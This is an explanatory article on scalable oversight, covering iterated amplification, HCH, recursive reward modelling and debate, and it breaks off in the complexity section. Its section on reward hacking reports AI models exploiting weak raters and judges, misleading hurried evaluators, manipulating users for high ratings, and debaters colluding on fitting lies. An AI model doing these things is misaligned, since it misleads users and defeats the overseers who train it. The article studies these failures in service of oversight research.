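# Iterated amplification and debate: what each assumes about the human supervisor

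## Why direct human feedback runs out

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and debate are two proposals for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that a person can neither perform nor check unaided. Both came out of OpenAI in 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described amplification, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate. Both are methods of scalable oversight, which aims to let a supervisor give accurate feedback on work beyond the supervisor's own ability. The supervisor is a person, or a weaker model that people trust enough to stand in for one. It is easier to see what each scheme needs from that supervisor after looking at the ordinary method, in which a person tells the model how well it did.

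### Where a training signal comes from

Training adjusts a machine-learning model so that it scores better, and the training signal is the information used to score it. In supervised learning, the signal is a label, the correct answer to an example, which the model learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a reward, a number that grades what the model did, which the model learns to increase. Someone or something has to produce the signal in both cases.

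For some tasks, a program can produce the training signal. The rules of Go determine who won, so a computer can play against itself and score every game. Most useful tasks have no such program. For example, nobody has written one that measures how good a summary of a news story is. For these tasks, people supply the signal by demonstrating the task or rating attempts at it. In a demonstration, a person labels an image, steers a robot arm or writes the reply a chatbot should have given, and the model learns to imitate them. In rating, the model produces outputs and a person grades them or picks the better of two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives two practical reasons to use rating. It is quicker and cheaper than writing, and a comparison shows which of two passable replies is better, which a single demonstration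 cannot do.

Direct human feedback means training a model on a person's unaided ratings or comparisons. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then shifts the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more outputs than raters could read.

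Direct human feedback assumes that the supervisor can do the task, or can at least recognise good work. Random slips by the raters matter little, since they tend to cancel out over many examples. But if the mistakes are systematic, so that raters reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer.

### Three levels of difficulty

Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much of that assumption holds. The easiest are tasks a person can do, such as classifying an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Imitation is enough to train a model on these, though the model also learns any biases in the demonstrations.

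"AI Safety via Debate" next considers tasks that a person cannot do but can check. Its example is a simulated robot that has to perform a backflip through controls no human body has. Hardly anyone could work out the commands, but anyone watching can tell a backflip from a fall. The paper compares the step from doing to checking with the step from P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, to NP, the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to fill in. Human ratings can therefore train a model to exceed its supervisor's own skill, but only as far as the supervisor can judge quality.

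At the third level the supervisor can neither perform the task nor judge the result. The behaviour may be too hard to understand without help, or an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network as examples. They describe some of these tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge an agent that does.

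Their worked example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A developer who wants a model to make such choices well could train it to agree with planners' verdicts, but those verdicts may be far from the best choice, and the model would inherit the planners' limits. The developer could instead train the model to predict how real systems fare, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. A quick measure such as passengers' stated satisfaction would arrive in time but leave out most of the question. A sound comparison has to cover likely ridership, bottlenecks, delays, the disruption of construction, maintenance, which groups of residents each design would serve badly, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Some of these are matters of fact and some of value, and nobody holds them all in mind at once. Amplification starts from the observation that no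 single item on the list looks hopeless.

Whether a supervisor can check a model's work depends on the supervisor's time as well as on the task. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers could eventually verify it, but nobody would pay them to do so for a single training example, so the contract is effectively uncheckable for training.

Direct human feedback is already unreliable for some oversight work, at least when it comes from ordinary raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe checking the facts in AI outputs as already challenging for people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked crowdworkers 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer faces, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive, and took the plurality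 answer on each. These small committees were right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for an AI model working alone. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only datasets on which the models they screened scored below 70%, and a panel of specialists might have done better. Still, feedback that is wrong on more than a third of such questions is a poor training signal. The committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so human judgment could still add to the model's.

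### Reward hacking

Training pushes a model toward high scores, and exploiting mistakes in the scoring is one way to get them. Noisy feedback is therefore a more serious problem than it would be if the model merely absorbed the noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts, without improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from specification gaming, a broader term for any case where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not its intent. In reward hacking, the system exploits the reward or the measuring device itself.

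In the older examples, anyone who looked at the outputs could see that something had gone wrong. A boat in a video game went round in circles, hitting the same target for points. A summarising model was rewarded for its ROUGE score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, and it learned to write summaries that people could barely read.

Things are worse when the thing with the exploitable errors is the person looking. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to run together:

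- $R^*$, what the developer truly wants, such as a correct answer;
- $R^{\text{human}}$, the rating that a real person gives, usually under time pressure;
- $R^{\text{train}}$, the cheap automatic stand-in for that rating, such as the score from a reward model.

A person will reject a model's work on sight if it exploits the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$, but will approve it if the gap is between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$. Hurried raters rely on shortcuts and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. For example, raters reward informative answers, which are often longer, so a reward model may learn that longer is better, and training then produces padding. Christiano and colleagues foresaw a more serious version of this problem, in which an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction ends up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating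 users into giving high ratings.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long passages and gave people three minutes to judge each answer. With a reward model built from general human preferences, RLHF raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed correctness, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward model never received the passages. The model being trained received them cut so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to settle the answer. When they restored the text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from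 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the rise in accepted errors should not be used to estimate what RLHF normally does. It better illustrates that direct feedback depends on the source of the reward being able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The reward model could not do this without the passages, and training against it hardly improved correctness.

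The problem is likely to grow as a model becomes more capable than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. Training makes every accepted kind of answer more likely. While right answers are easy to find, the model can get its reward by giving them. As tasks get harder, right answers become harder to produce and the supervisor would accept a larger set of wrong ones. A stronger model is also better at searching that set. Past some point, a convincing wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one, and the supervisor cannot mark it down because, by hypothesis, they cannot see the flaw.

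The measurements fit this account only in part. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games with planted loopholes and found that most of them hacked more often as the tasks got harder. *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, found smaller gaps for stronger models, though never zero. These results are probably compatible, because the stronger models could do more of the work that the specification asked for and so had less need of tricks. *SpecBench* could measure the gap because it had hidden tests, which tasks of the third kind lack. Extra ability on its own therefore does not seem to make models hack more, and *EvalSafetyGap* draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

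Experiments with AI judges give more direct evidence about the gap between model and supervisor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that hacking came faster when they weakened the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used very small models on school mathematics and found that the depth of the hacking tracked the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong, with no clear sign that the size of the gap also mattered. Twelve pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. Under either explanation, training will exploit a supervisor whose judgement fails on the task at hand.

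### Replacing the rater with a model

One response to scarce and fallible raters is to replace them with a language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model judges each output, and its verdict becomes the reward. In Constitutional AI, an early version, a model criticises and revises outputs according to a written list of rules, and developers train on the results. AI feedback costs less than human rating and covers more tasks, since a judge that reads ordinary language can score almost any task without anyone engineering a reward for it. Kenton and colleagues expect that developers will naturally use each generation of models to judge the next.

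RLAIF still depends on the judge recognising good work. When a previous-generation model judges its successor, the supervisor is almost inevitably weaker than the system it supervises. People still write the rules and supply whatever feedback shapes the judge, but training does not penalise flaws that neither they nor the judge can detect.

### What better oversight would have to achieve

Shah and colleagues, who call scalable oversight "amplified oversight", say it aims for feedback on each output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all of the reasons why the AI system produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. For example, someone trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, knows the rules of the game but not why the program chose that move over the others. If they knew the reasons and had enough time to think them through, they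 could rate the move.

No such person exists, so nobody can directly measure a method against this standard on the tasks that matter most. Even if a method met the standard, accurate feedback on every training example would only remove errors in the training signal. The model may still behave badly in situations unlike those it met in training, and Shah and colleagues leave that problem to other methods.

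A supervisor could ask the system, or a copy of it, for its reasons, but this is risky because a model that can write a convincing wrong answer can also write a convincing explanation for it. The study by Shi and colleagues shows how help can backfire even without any intent to deceive. When a model offered crowdworkers three candidate answers with short rationales, their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that the same model got wrong when answering alone, where a supervisor is most needed, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the fall.

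Amplification and debate are two ways of structuring the help that AI gives the supervisor. In amplification, the supervisor splits a hard question into easier subquestions, puts them to several copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer on its own, a step called distillation, and the supervisor repeats the process with better assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in a zero-sum game, and the supervisor judges. Proponents hope that sustaining a lie is harder than refuting it, so that a judge who would never have found the flaw in an answer only has to recognise it once an opponent points it out.

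## How iterated amplification and distillation trains a model

In iterated amplification, as in ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from an expert's answers, but the expert uses the model while producing them. This only works if the expert adds something, since an expert who just copied the model's answers would teach it nothing.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the human expert, $X$ for the model in training, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for $H$ working with several copies of the current $X$. To answer a question $Q$, $H$ asks $X$ a helpful subquestion $Q_1$ and gets an answer $A_1$. $H$ then asks $Q_2$, which can build on $A_1$, and continues this way for a fixed number of rounds before giving a final answer $A$. In the distillation step, $X$ learns to predict $A$ from $Q$ alone.

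Training $X$ takes far more answers than a person could produce this way, so a second model, the human predictor $H'$, is trained to imitate $H$. It only has to learn which subquestions $H$ asks and how $H$ combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues expected this to take much less data than learning the whole task.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with $X$'s help, and the system stores a transcript of each one, $\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_n, A_n, A)$.
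2. $H'$ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict $H$'s subquestions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and answers many more questions with $X$'s help. The system keeps only the question and the final answer, $(Q, A)$.
4. $X$ trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

$H$ has to keep producing new transcripts throughout training, rather than only at the start, because $X$'s replies change as it learns. A predictor trained only on how $H$ responds to $X$'s early, garbled replies may not accurately predict what $H$ would do with sensible ones.

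$H$ also needs some access to the facts. Many questions come with a large body of material, such as a hundred-page design document, which $H$ may never read in full. $H$ can look at small parts of it as needed and split the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. In the experiments, $H$ looked up facts by asking "primitive" questions, which the system answered correctly and immediately from the data without involving $X$.

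### One question worked through

One of the experimental tasks was to apply a permutation many times over. A permutation $\sigma$ is a rule that sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. $\sigma^{13}(x)$ is the element reached by starting at $x$ and applying the rule 13 times. $H$ splits such questions by halving the exponent:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

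Take a permutation of eight elements, the size at which training began, that moves them round the cycle 1 → 5 → 2 → 8 → 3 → 7 → 4 → 6 → 1. The question is $\sigma^{13}(1)$. Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, the exchange goes as follows:

- $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^6(1)$, and $X$ replies 4.
- $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^6(4)$, and $X$ replies 3.
- $H$ asks the primitive question $\sigma(3)$ and gets 7.
- $H$ gives 7 as the answer.

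$H'$ trains on the whole exchange, so it can learn to halve the exponent, ask twice, and add one lookup if the exponent was odd. $X$ trains only on the question $\sigma^{13}(1)$ and its answer, 7, without the intermediate answers 4 and 3.

$X$ can only help here if it has already learned sixth powers. It learned them in the same way, from exchanges in which $H$ asked for $\sigma^3(1)$, got 8, asked for $\sigma^3(8)$ and got 4. $H$ can find third powers without $X$, using three lookups: 1 goes to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 8. $X$ therefore learns smaller exponents first. Initially its answers are random, and $H$ gets only the squares and cubes right. Once $X$ has learned those, $H$ can answer correctly for exponents from 4 to 7, then from 8 to 15 once $X$ has learned these too, and so on up to 63, the largest exponent in the task.

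Distillation saves work by letting $X$ give a sixth power in one step. Without a trained $X$, halving the exponent would save nothing, because someone would still have to split $\sigma^{13}$ into two sixth powers, those into four cubes, and the cubes into twelve lookups. The odd exponent adds one more lookup, which makes thirteen, the same number as applying $\sigma$ thirteen times.

In the same example, if $X$ had wrongly replied 2 to the first question, $H$ would have asked for $\sigma^6(2)$, received 1, looked up $\sigma(1)$ and answered 5. $H$ would have had no reason to suspect an error, and $X$ would have trained on the wrong answer.

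### A target that moves, and no outside score

$X$ learns to imitate a composite that contains $X$, so whenever $X$ improves, the answers it imitates improve too. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the process in separate stages, which are easier to follow. A system $X_k$ answers the simpler questions, the user combines its answers into a best guess at the hard one, and a stronger system $X_{k+1}$ trains on that guess as though it were correct. $X_{k+1}$ then answers the simpler questions in the next round.

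In the 2018 experiments, the stages ran as one continuous process, so the training target shifted with every update, which can make training unstable. To reduce this, Christiano and colleagues had the composite query a running average of recent versions of $X$, which early trials suggested was more stable. They also tracked the accuracy of $X$ and of the composite separately on the permutation task. $X$ always lagged behind the composite it was imitating. At each level of difficulty, the composite did slightly worse than $X$ did one level down, because it needed several correct answers from that lower level to get one answer right.

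The process advances only if a person coordinating several copies of $X$ does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the gain can be small. If ten copies working together did only 10% better than one, $X$ could still learn from the composite. The copies can also work one after another, so the process isn't limited to problems that can be worked on in parallel.

The process closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. In expert iteration, a neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. The network then trains on what the search found, which makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. Unlike amplification, the search optimises an external objective, since the rules of the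 game determine who has won.

Amplification has no external objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how $H$ splits the question and combines the replies. In the transit example, $H$ might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. $H$ must then decide how much disruption is worth accepting for a better service. The training pair includes the result of that judgement, so $X$ learns $H$'s values along with $H$'s competence. The lack of an external objective makes the method attractive for tasks that nobody can score, but it also removes a safeguard. If AlphaZero's search favours a bad move, it will tend to lose games and training will correct it. If $H$ habitually leaves maintenance costs out of the comparison, $X$ will learn to leave them out too, and no final score will reveal the omission.

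$H$ splits problems only to generate training data, one level at a time, so the trained $X$ may reach its answers differently from $H$. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a small Transformer (the type of neural network used in current language models) as $X$.

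| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is $\sigma^k(x)$? | Ask for half the power, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values sum to over all inputs matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first wildcard, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
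| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing $x$? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The baseline was a model trained by supervised learning on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than the baseline. It also took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to make its own training data. Each answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$. The system then trained on each answer about ten times, so producing an answer took roughly as much computation as training on it.

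Amplification needed far less work from the expert than supervised learning did. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called on $H$ between 6,000 and 24,000 times. That is at least a several-hundredfold reduction, but it is a poor guide to how much human labour a realistic task would need. $H'$ could learn from so few examples because $H$ was following a short, fixed rule. In the permutation task, for instance, the system wrote exponents in binary, where halving a number and dropping any remainder means deleting its last digit, so 1101 (thirteen) becomes 110 (six). Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, and think that predicting a real person might take a high-quality language model.

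In these experiments, $H$ was a hand-written program rather than a person. It split every question the same way and made no mistakes, and the paper says that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The tasks also had computable answers, which made performance easy to measure, but amplification is not needed for such tasks.

The experimenters also simplified the choice of practice questions. $X$ has to train on the questions people care about and on every subquestion that $H$ might ask. For the permutation task, they could choose the exponents so that each subquestion was reasonably likely to appear in training. A developer who wanted advice on transit systems would have to work out what all the subquestions look like and make sure $X$ trained on them.

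The experiments show that the loop can work as a training procedure. A model that starts by answering at random can gradually learn to answer hard questions without being given the correct answers, as long as something reliable splits the questions into subquestions and combines the results. This was not obvious beforehand, because a model trained on its own output could have converged on nonsense.

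### The idealised limit

If distillation worked perfectly, $X$ would answer exactly as $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ would. The $X$ that $H$ consults would then behave like $H$ consulting $X$, and so on at every level. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018) calls this idealised process HCH, a recursive acronym for the title. In HCH, a person answers questions with access to a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer with access to the machine.

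Write $H[M]$ for the answers that a person gives when they can consult a machine $M$. HCH is a machine that satisfies

$$M = H[M].$$

The construction can start with a person working alone, $M_0$. Each further level is a person who can consult the level below, $M_{n+1} = H[M_n]$. If everyone in the resulting tree asks five subquestions and there are ten levels below the top, the bottom level has $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, people. Christiano and colleagues hope the trained model will approximate a team of copies of $H$ that is exponentially large in this sense.

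In a comment on Christiano's essay, a reader called cousin_it objected that the equation probably has many solutions, some of them strange. In an extreme case, the person passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. Every possible machine then satisfies $M = H[M]$, including one that talks nonsense, so the quality of HCH depends on what the person adds at each level. Training would not help, because a model that began with random answers would learn to reproduce them.

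HCH lets us ask separately whether the ideal is good and whether training can reach it. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise model available of what a person would conclude on ideal reflection, but conceded that it was "a pretty problematic model". Even if HCH were a perfect ideal, a trained model might not be able to match it. With enough levels, a tree of people could examine every possible continuation of a chess game and play perfectly. A neural network has limited computation for each answer, so distillation can match the tree only when a shorter computation gives the same answer.

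### Learning from rewards instead of answers

In the 2018 experiments, $X$ learned by predicting the composite's answers. It could instead learn from the composite's ratings. $X$ would propose an answer, $H$ would score it with help from other copies of $X$, and reinforcement learning would push $X$ towards higher scores. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would work this way. The choice matters for safety because imitation gives $X$ little reason to go beyond what the composite would have written, while training on scores can lead $X$ to outperform its assessor, as in ordinary RLHF, but can also reward it for exploiting the assessor's mistakes. How much harder the assessor is to fool than an unaided person depends on how good the copies' help is.

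Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind developed this version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and called it recursive reward modelling. The first agent, $A_1$, learns from ordinary human feedback through a reward model. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, $A_2$, which in turn helps to evaluate $A_3$. An agent might help by summarising large amounts of data, solving a subproblem that the user has separated out, or interpreting the internal workings of the agent being evaluated.

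One of their examples is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to produce one score would be too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book, and most educated people could do them. The user scores the novel using these reports. The assistants also learn from reward modelling, each on its own narrower job. In the question-answering version of amplification, by contrast, a single model answers both the main question and its subquestions.

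Leike and colleagues call their scheme an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. It rests on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that led to it. They acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

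The user has to split the evaluation rather than the task, and the parts have to cover everything that matters. If nobody evaluates the novel's dialogue, the next agent can write it in whatever way raises the other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list things to check and another point out what the list omits. As the sequence of agents grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and works at a more abstract level. Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which the user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate their staff, and gives the chief executive instructions. They consider it an open question whether small errors by early agents lead to larger ones later.

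### How far anyone has run the loop on language models

The closest attempt with human supervisors is probably still a project at OpenAI. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised batches of those summaries, repeating the process until one summary covered the book.

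Hired labellers wrote some of the summaries for the model to imitate, and compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide a reward. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of the model's earlier summaries, so a labeller could supervise the summary of a whole novel without reading the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

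On a seven-point scale, labellers gave over 5% of the best model's book summaries a 6 and over 15% a 5. They sometimes gave human summaries those scores too, but the model's average was well below the human average. Iteration seems to have helped less than the scheme gave reason to hope. A model trained only on the first batch of passages and the one summary above them did about as well as models trained on the full tree.

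Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific instance of iterated amplification, but it leaves out much of the loop. A fixed program split up the task, so people never had to decide which subquestions to ask. They also did not distil the tree into one model that could read a book and summarise it directly, so the finished system still has to build the whole tree for every new book. Distilling it would have required a model that could take in far more text at once, and would have saved little computation, since most of the work was at the bottom of the tree. The project does show that people can usefully train a model on a task too long for them to check unaided, by relying on the model's own work at the level below.

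Nobody seems to have published a run of the full loop on a language model, in which a person chooses the subquestions, combines the replies and repeats the process with each newly distilled model. Recent work on scalable oversight still cites the 2018 paper when describing the method, including *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among existing proposals. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) groups amplification with the book-summarising work and offers its own method for tasks that do not split easily. A company could have run the loop without publishing it, so the lack of a published run is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

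### Deep Cogito's use of the name

Since 2025, Deep Cogito has released a series of language models that it says it trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes a two-step cycle. In the amplification step, the model reaches a better answer than it would give straight away by using extra computation, for example to reason step by step, verify answers or sample several responses. In the distillation step, the model trains on the results so that it can give better answers without the extra computation.

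Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes training models to anticipate the outcome of their own reasoning, with AlphaGo as the template. The method outwardly resembles the 2018 algorithm, but no person splits questions or combines answers. For the largest model in the release, the training signal covered the reasoning itself as well as the final answer. The post mentions people only once, in a note that the company spent less than $3.5 million on eight models, including "synthetic and human data generation". People therefore supplied some of the data, but the post does not specify what they did or whether they judged anything.

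Without a supervisor, it is unclear where the standard for a better answer comes from. In AlphaGo it comes from the rules of Go, and in Christiano and colleagues' method it comes from $H$. Developers can check answers automatically in mathematics or programming, but Deep Cogito says it used the method in every domain, including those without such checks, and does not explain what identifies the better answer there. Outsiders cannot find out from the code or data either. For version 2.1 of the model, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code, no account of the data behind the finished model and no peer-reviewed paper.

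The company reports strong benchmark results and says that its largest version 2 model uses reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a rival model. If these figures are accurate, they suggest that a model can learn to keep some of the benefit of its own longer reasoning. They are not evidence that a human supervisor can steer the process.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the words still more loosely. In its "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline, a teacher model from DeepSeek generates five million examples of multi-step computer tasks for a smaller model to learn from. In iterated amplification, the help comes from copies of the learner, because the scheme is meant for tasks where no stronger teacher exists.

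## How debate trains a model

In amplification, someone has to answer every subquestion before the supervisor can combine the results. Debate uses a similar tree of questions, but the supervisor follows only one path down it, and two AI systems choose that path as they compete for the supervisor's verdict. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

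### The game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge:

1. Alice and Bob see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

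The judge also needs an instruction about what counts as winning, such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Alice and Bob are usually two copies of one model, which learns by self-play with the verdict as its reward. Its opponent therefore improves as it does. Beth Barnes, who tested debate rules with human players at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast that developers could start from an untrained model or an existing language model. She thought starting from an untrained model would be inefficient, because it would have to learn everything about the world from verdicts.

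Once training is over, nobody has to hold a debate. The model can state its answer, as in step 2, and stop.

Irving and colleagues advise against rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to score them by, and debaters with a shared reward could settle on lies that fit together. When their rewards are opposed, each gains by exposing the other's lies.

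### The central claim

Debate only helps if honest debaters tend to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar will usually lose to a competent opponent, and training will discourage lying. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, so it could hold for only some judges and questions.

If the claim holds, they hope for three more things. The first is that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for points the other has missed. The second is that self-play can get close to an equilibrium and stay there, which depends on the training algorithm as well as the judge. The third is that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures, since developers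 might otherwise not use debate.

Only the first hope follows at all closely from the central claim, and it concerns perfect play, which real training can only approximate. Irving and colleagues admit that they have no solid argument for their hope that debaters near an equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and the judge cannot tell whether anywhere else would be better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

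A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would have chosen Bali without thinking about passports, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate should therefore end when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

The four statements leave out most of what matters to the choice, such as beaches, temperatures and every other destination. They can still settle the question if both debaters are good. Bob would have raised a stronger objection to Alaska if he had known one, so his not raising one is evidence that none exists. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on far more continuations than anyone could examine, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about the opening, and a novice can see who won by counting the score.

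This reasoning depends on the opponent's skill, so a judge learns little from one debate between weak debaters. Barnes warned Filan that a transcript in which one side seems to win supports that side's answer only if the other side raised all the relevant criticisms.

It also leads to unusual rules. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses, so Alice could not answer Bali by switching to Hawaii. A debater also loses if a single flaw is exposed, however persuasive the rest of the case was. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find these rules unnatural and will need explicit instructions.

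A debate can be much shallower than the corresponding amplification tree because it follows only one path. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob can beat any other choice by naming a better one. With amplification, the supervisor would have to run something like a knockout tournament, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand destinations. Debate avoids this because Bob finds the rival destination himself. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks the subquestions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

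### Counting primes by halving

Debaters can shorten an argument that seems too long to debate because every step depends on the one before. They do this by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of counting prime numbers.

There are six primes from 0 to 15: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. They then do the same with that half.

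| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is three times five, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its two halves must also be wrong. If she had truthfully said six, she could have given the right count at every stage, and Bob could not have won.

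The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and test one number at the end. Doubling the range adds one round, so for numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are about $10^{30}$ candidates but only 100 rounds.

The debaters still have to do a lot of work to find the true counts. The number of steps in the best method that Irving and colleagues cite grows roughly as the square root of the range. Bob also has to know which half is wrong. If only one half were wrong each time and he picked at random, he would reach the false claim about 15 once in sixteen debates. With 100 rounds, he would almost never find the error.

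### The complexity result

To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, $H$, that outputs yes or no. $H$ runs in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for "quick", meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

When $H$ answers a question $q$ alone, it can handle the problems in P. When it only checks a proposed solution $x$, it can handle those in NP, where the answer is yes if some $x$ passes, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. In a two-statement debate, Alice says $x$ and Bob replies $y$. The answer is yes if Alice has a statement that survives every reply, or $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all":

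$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

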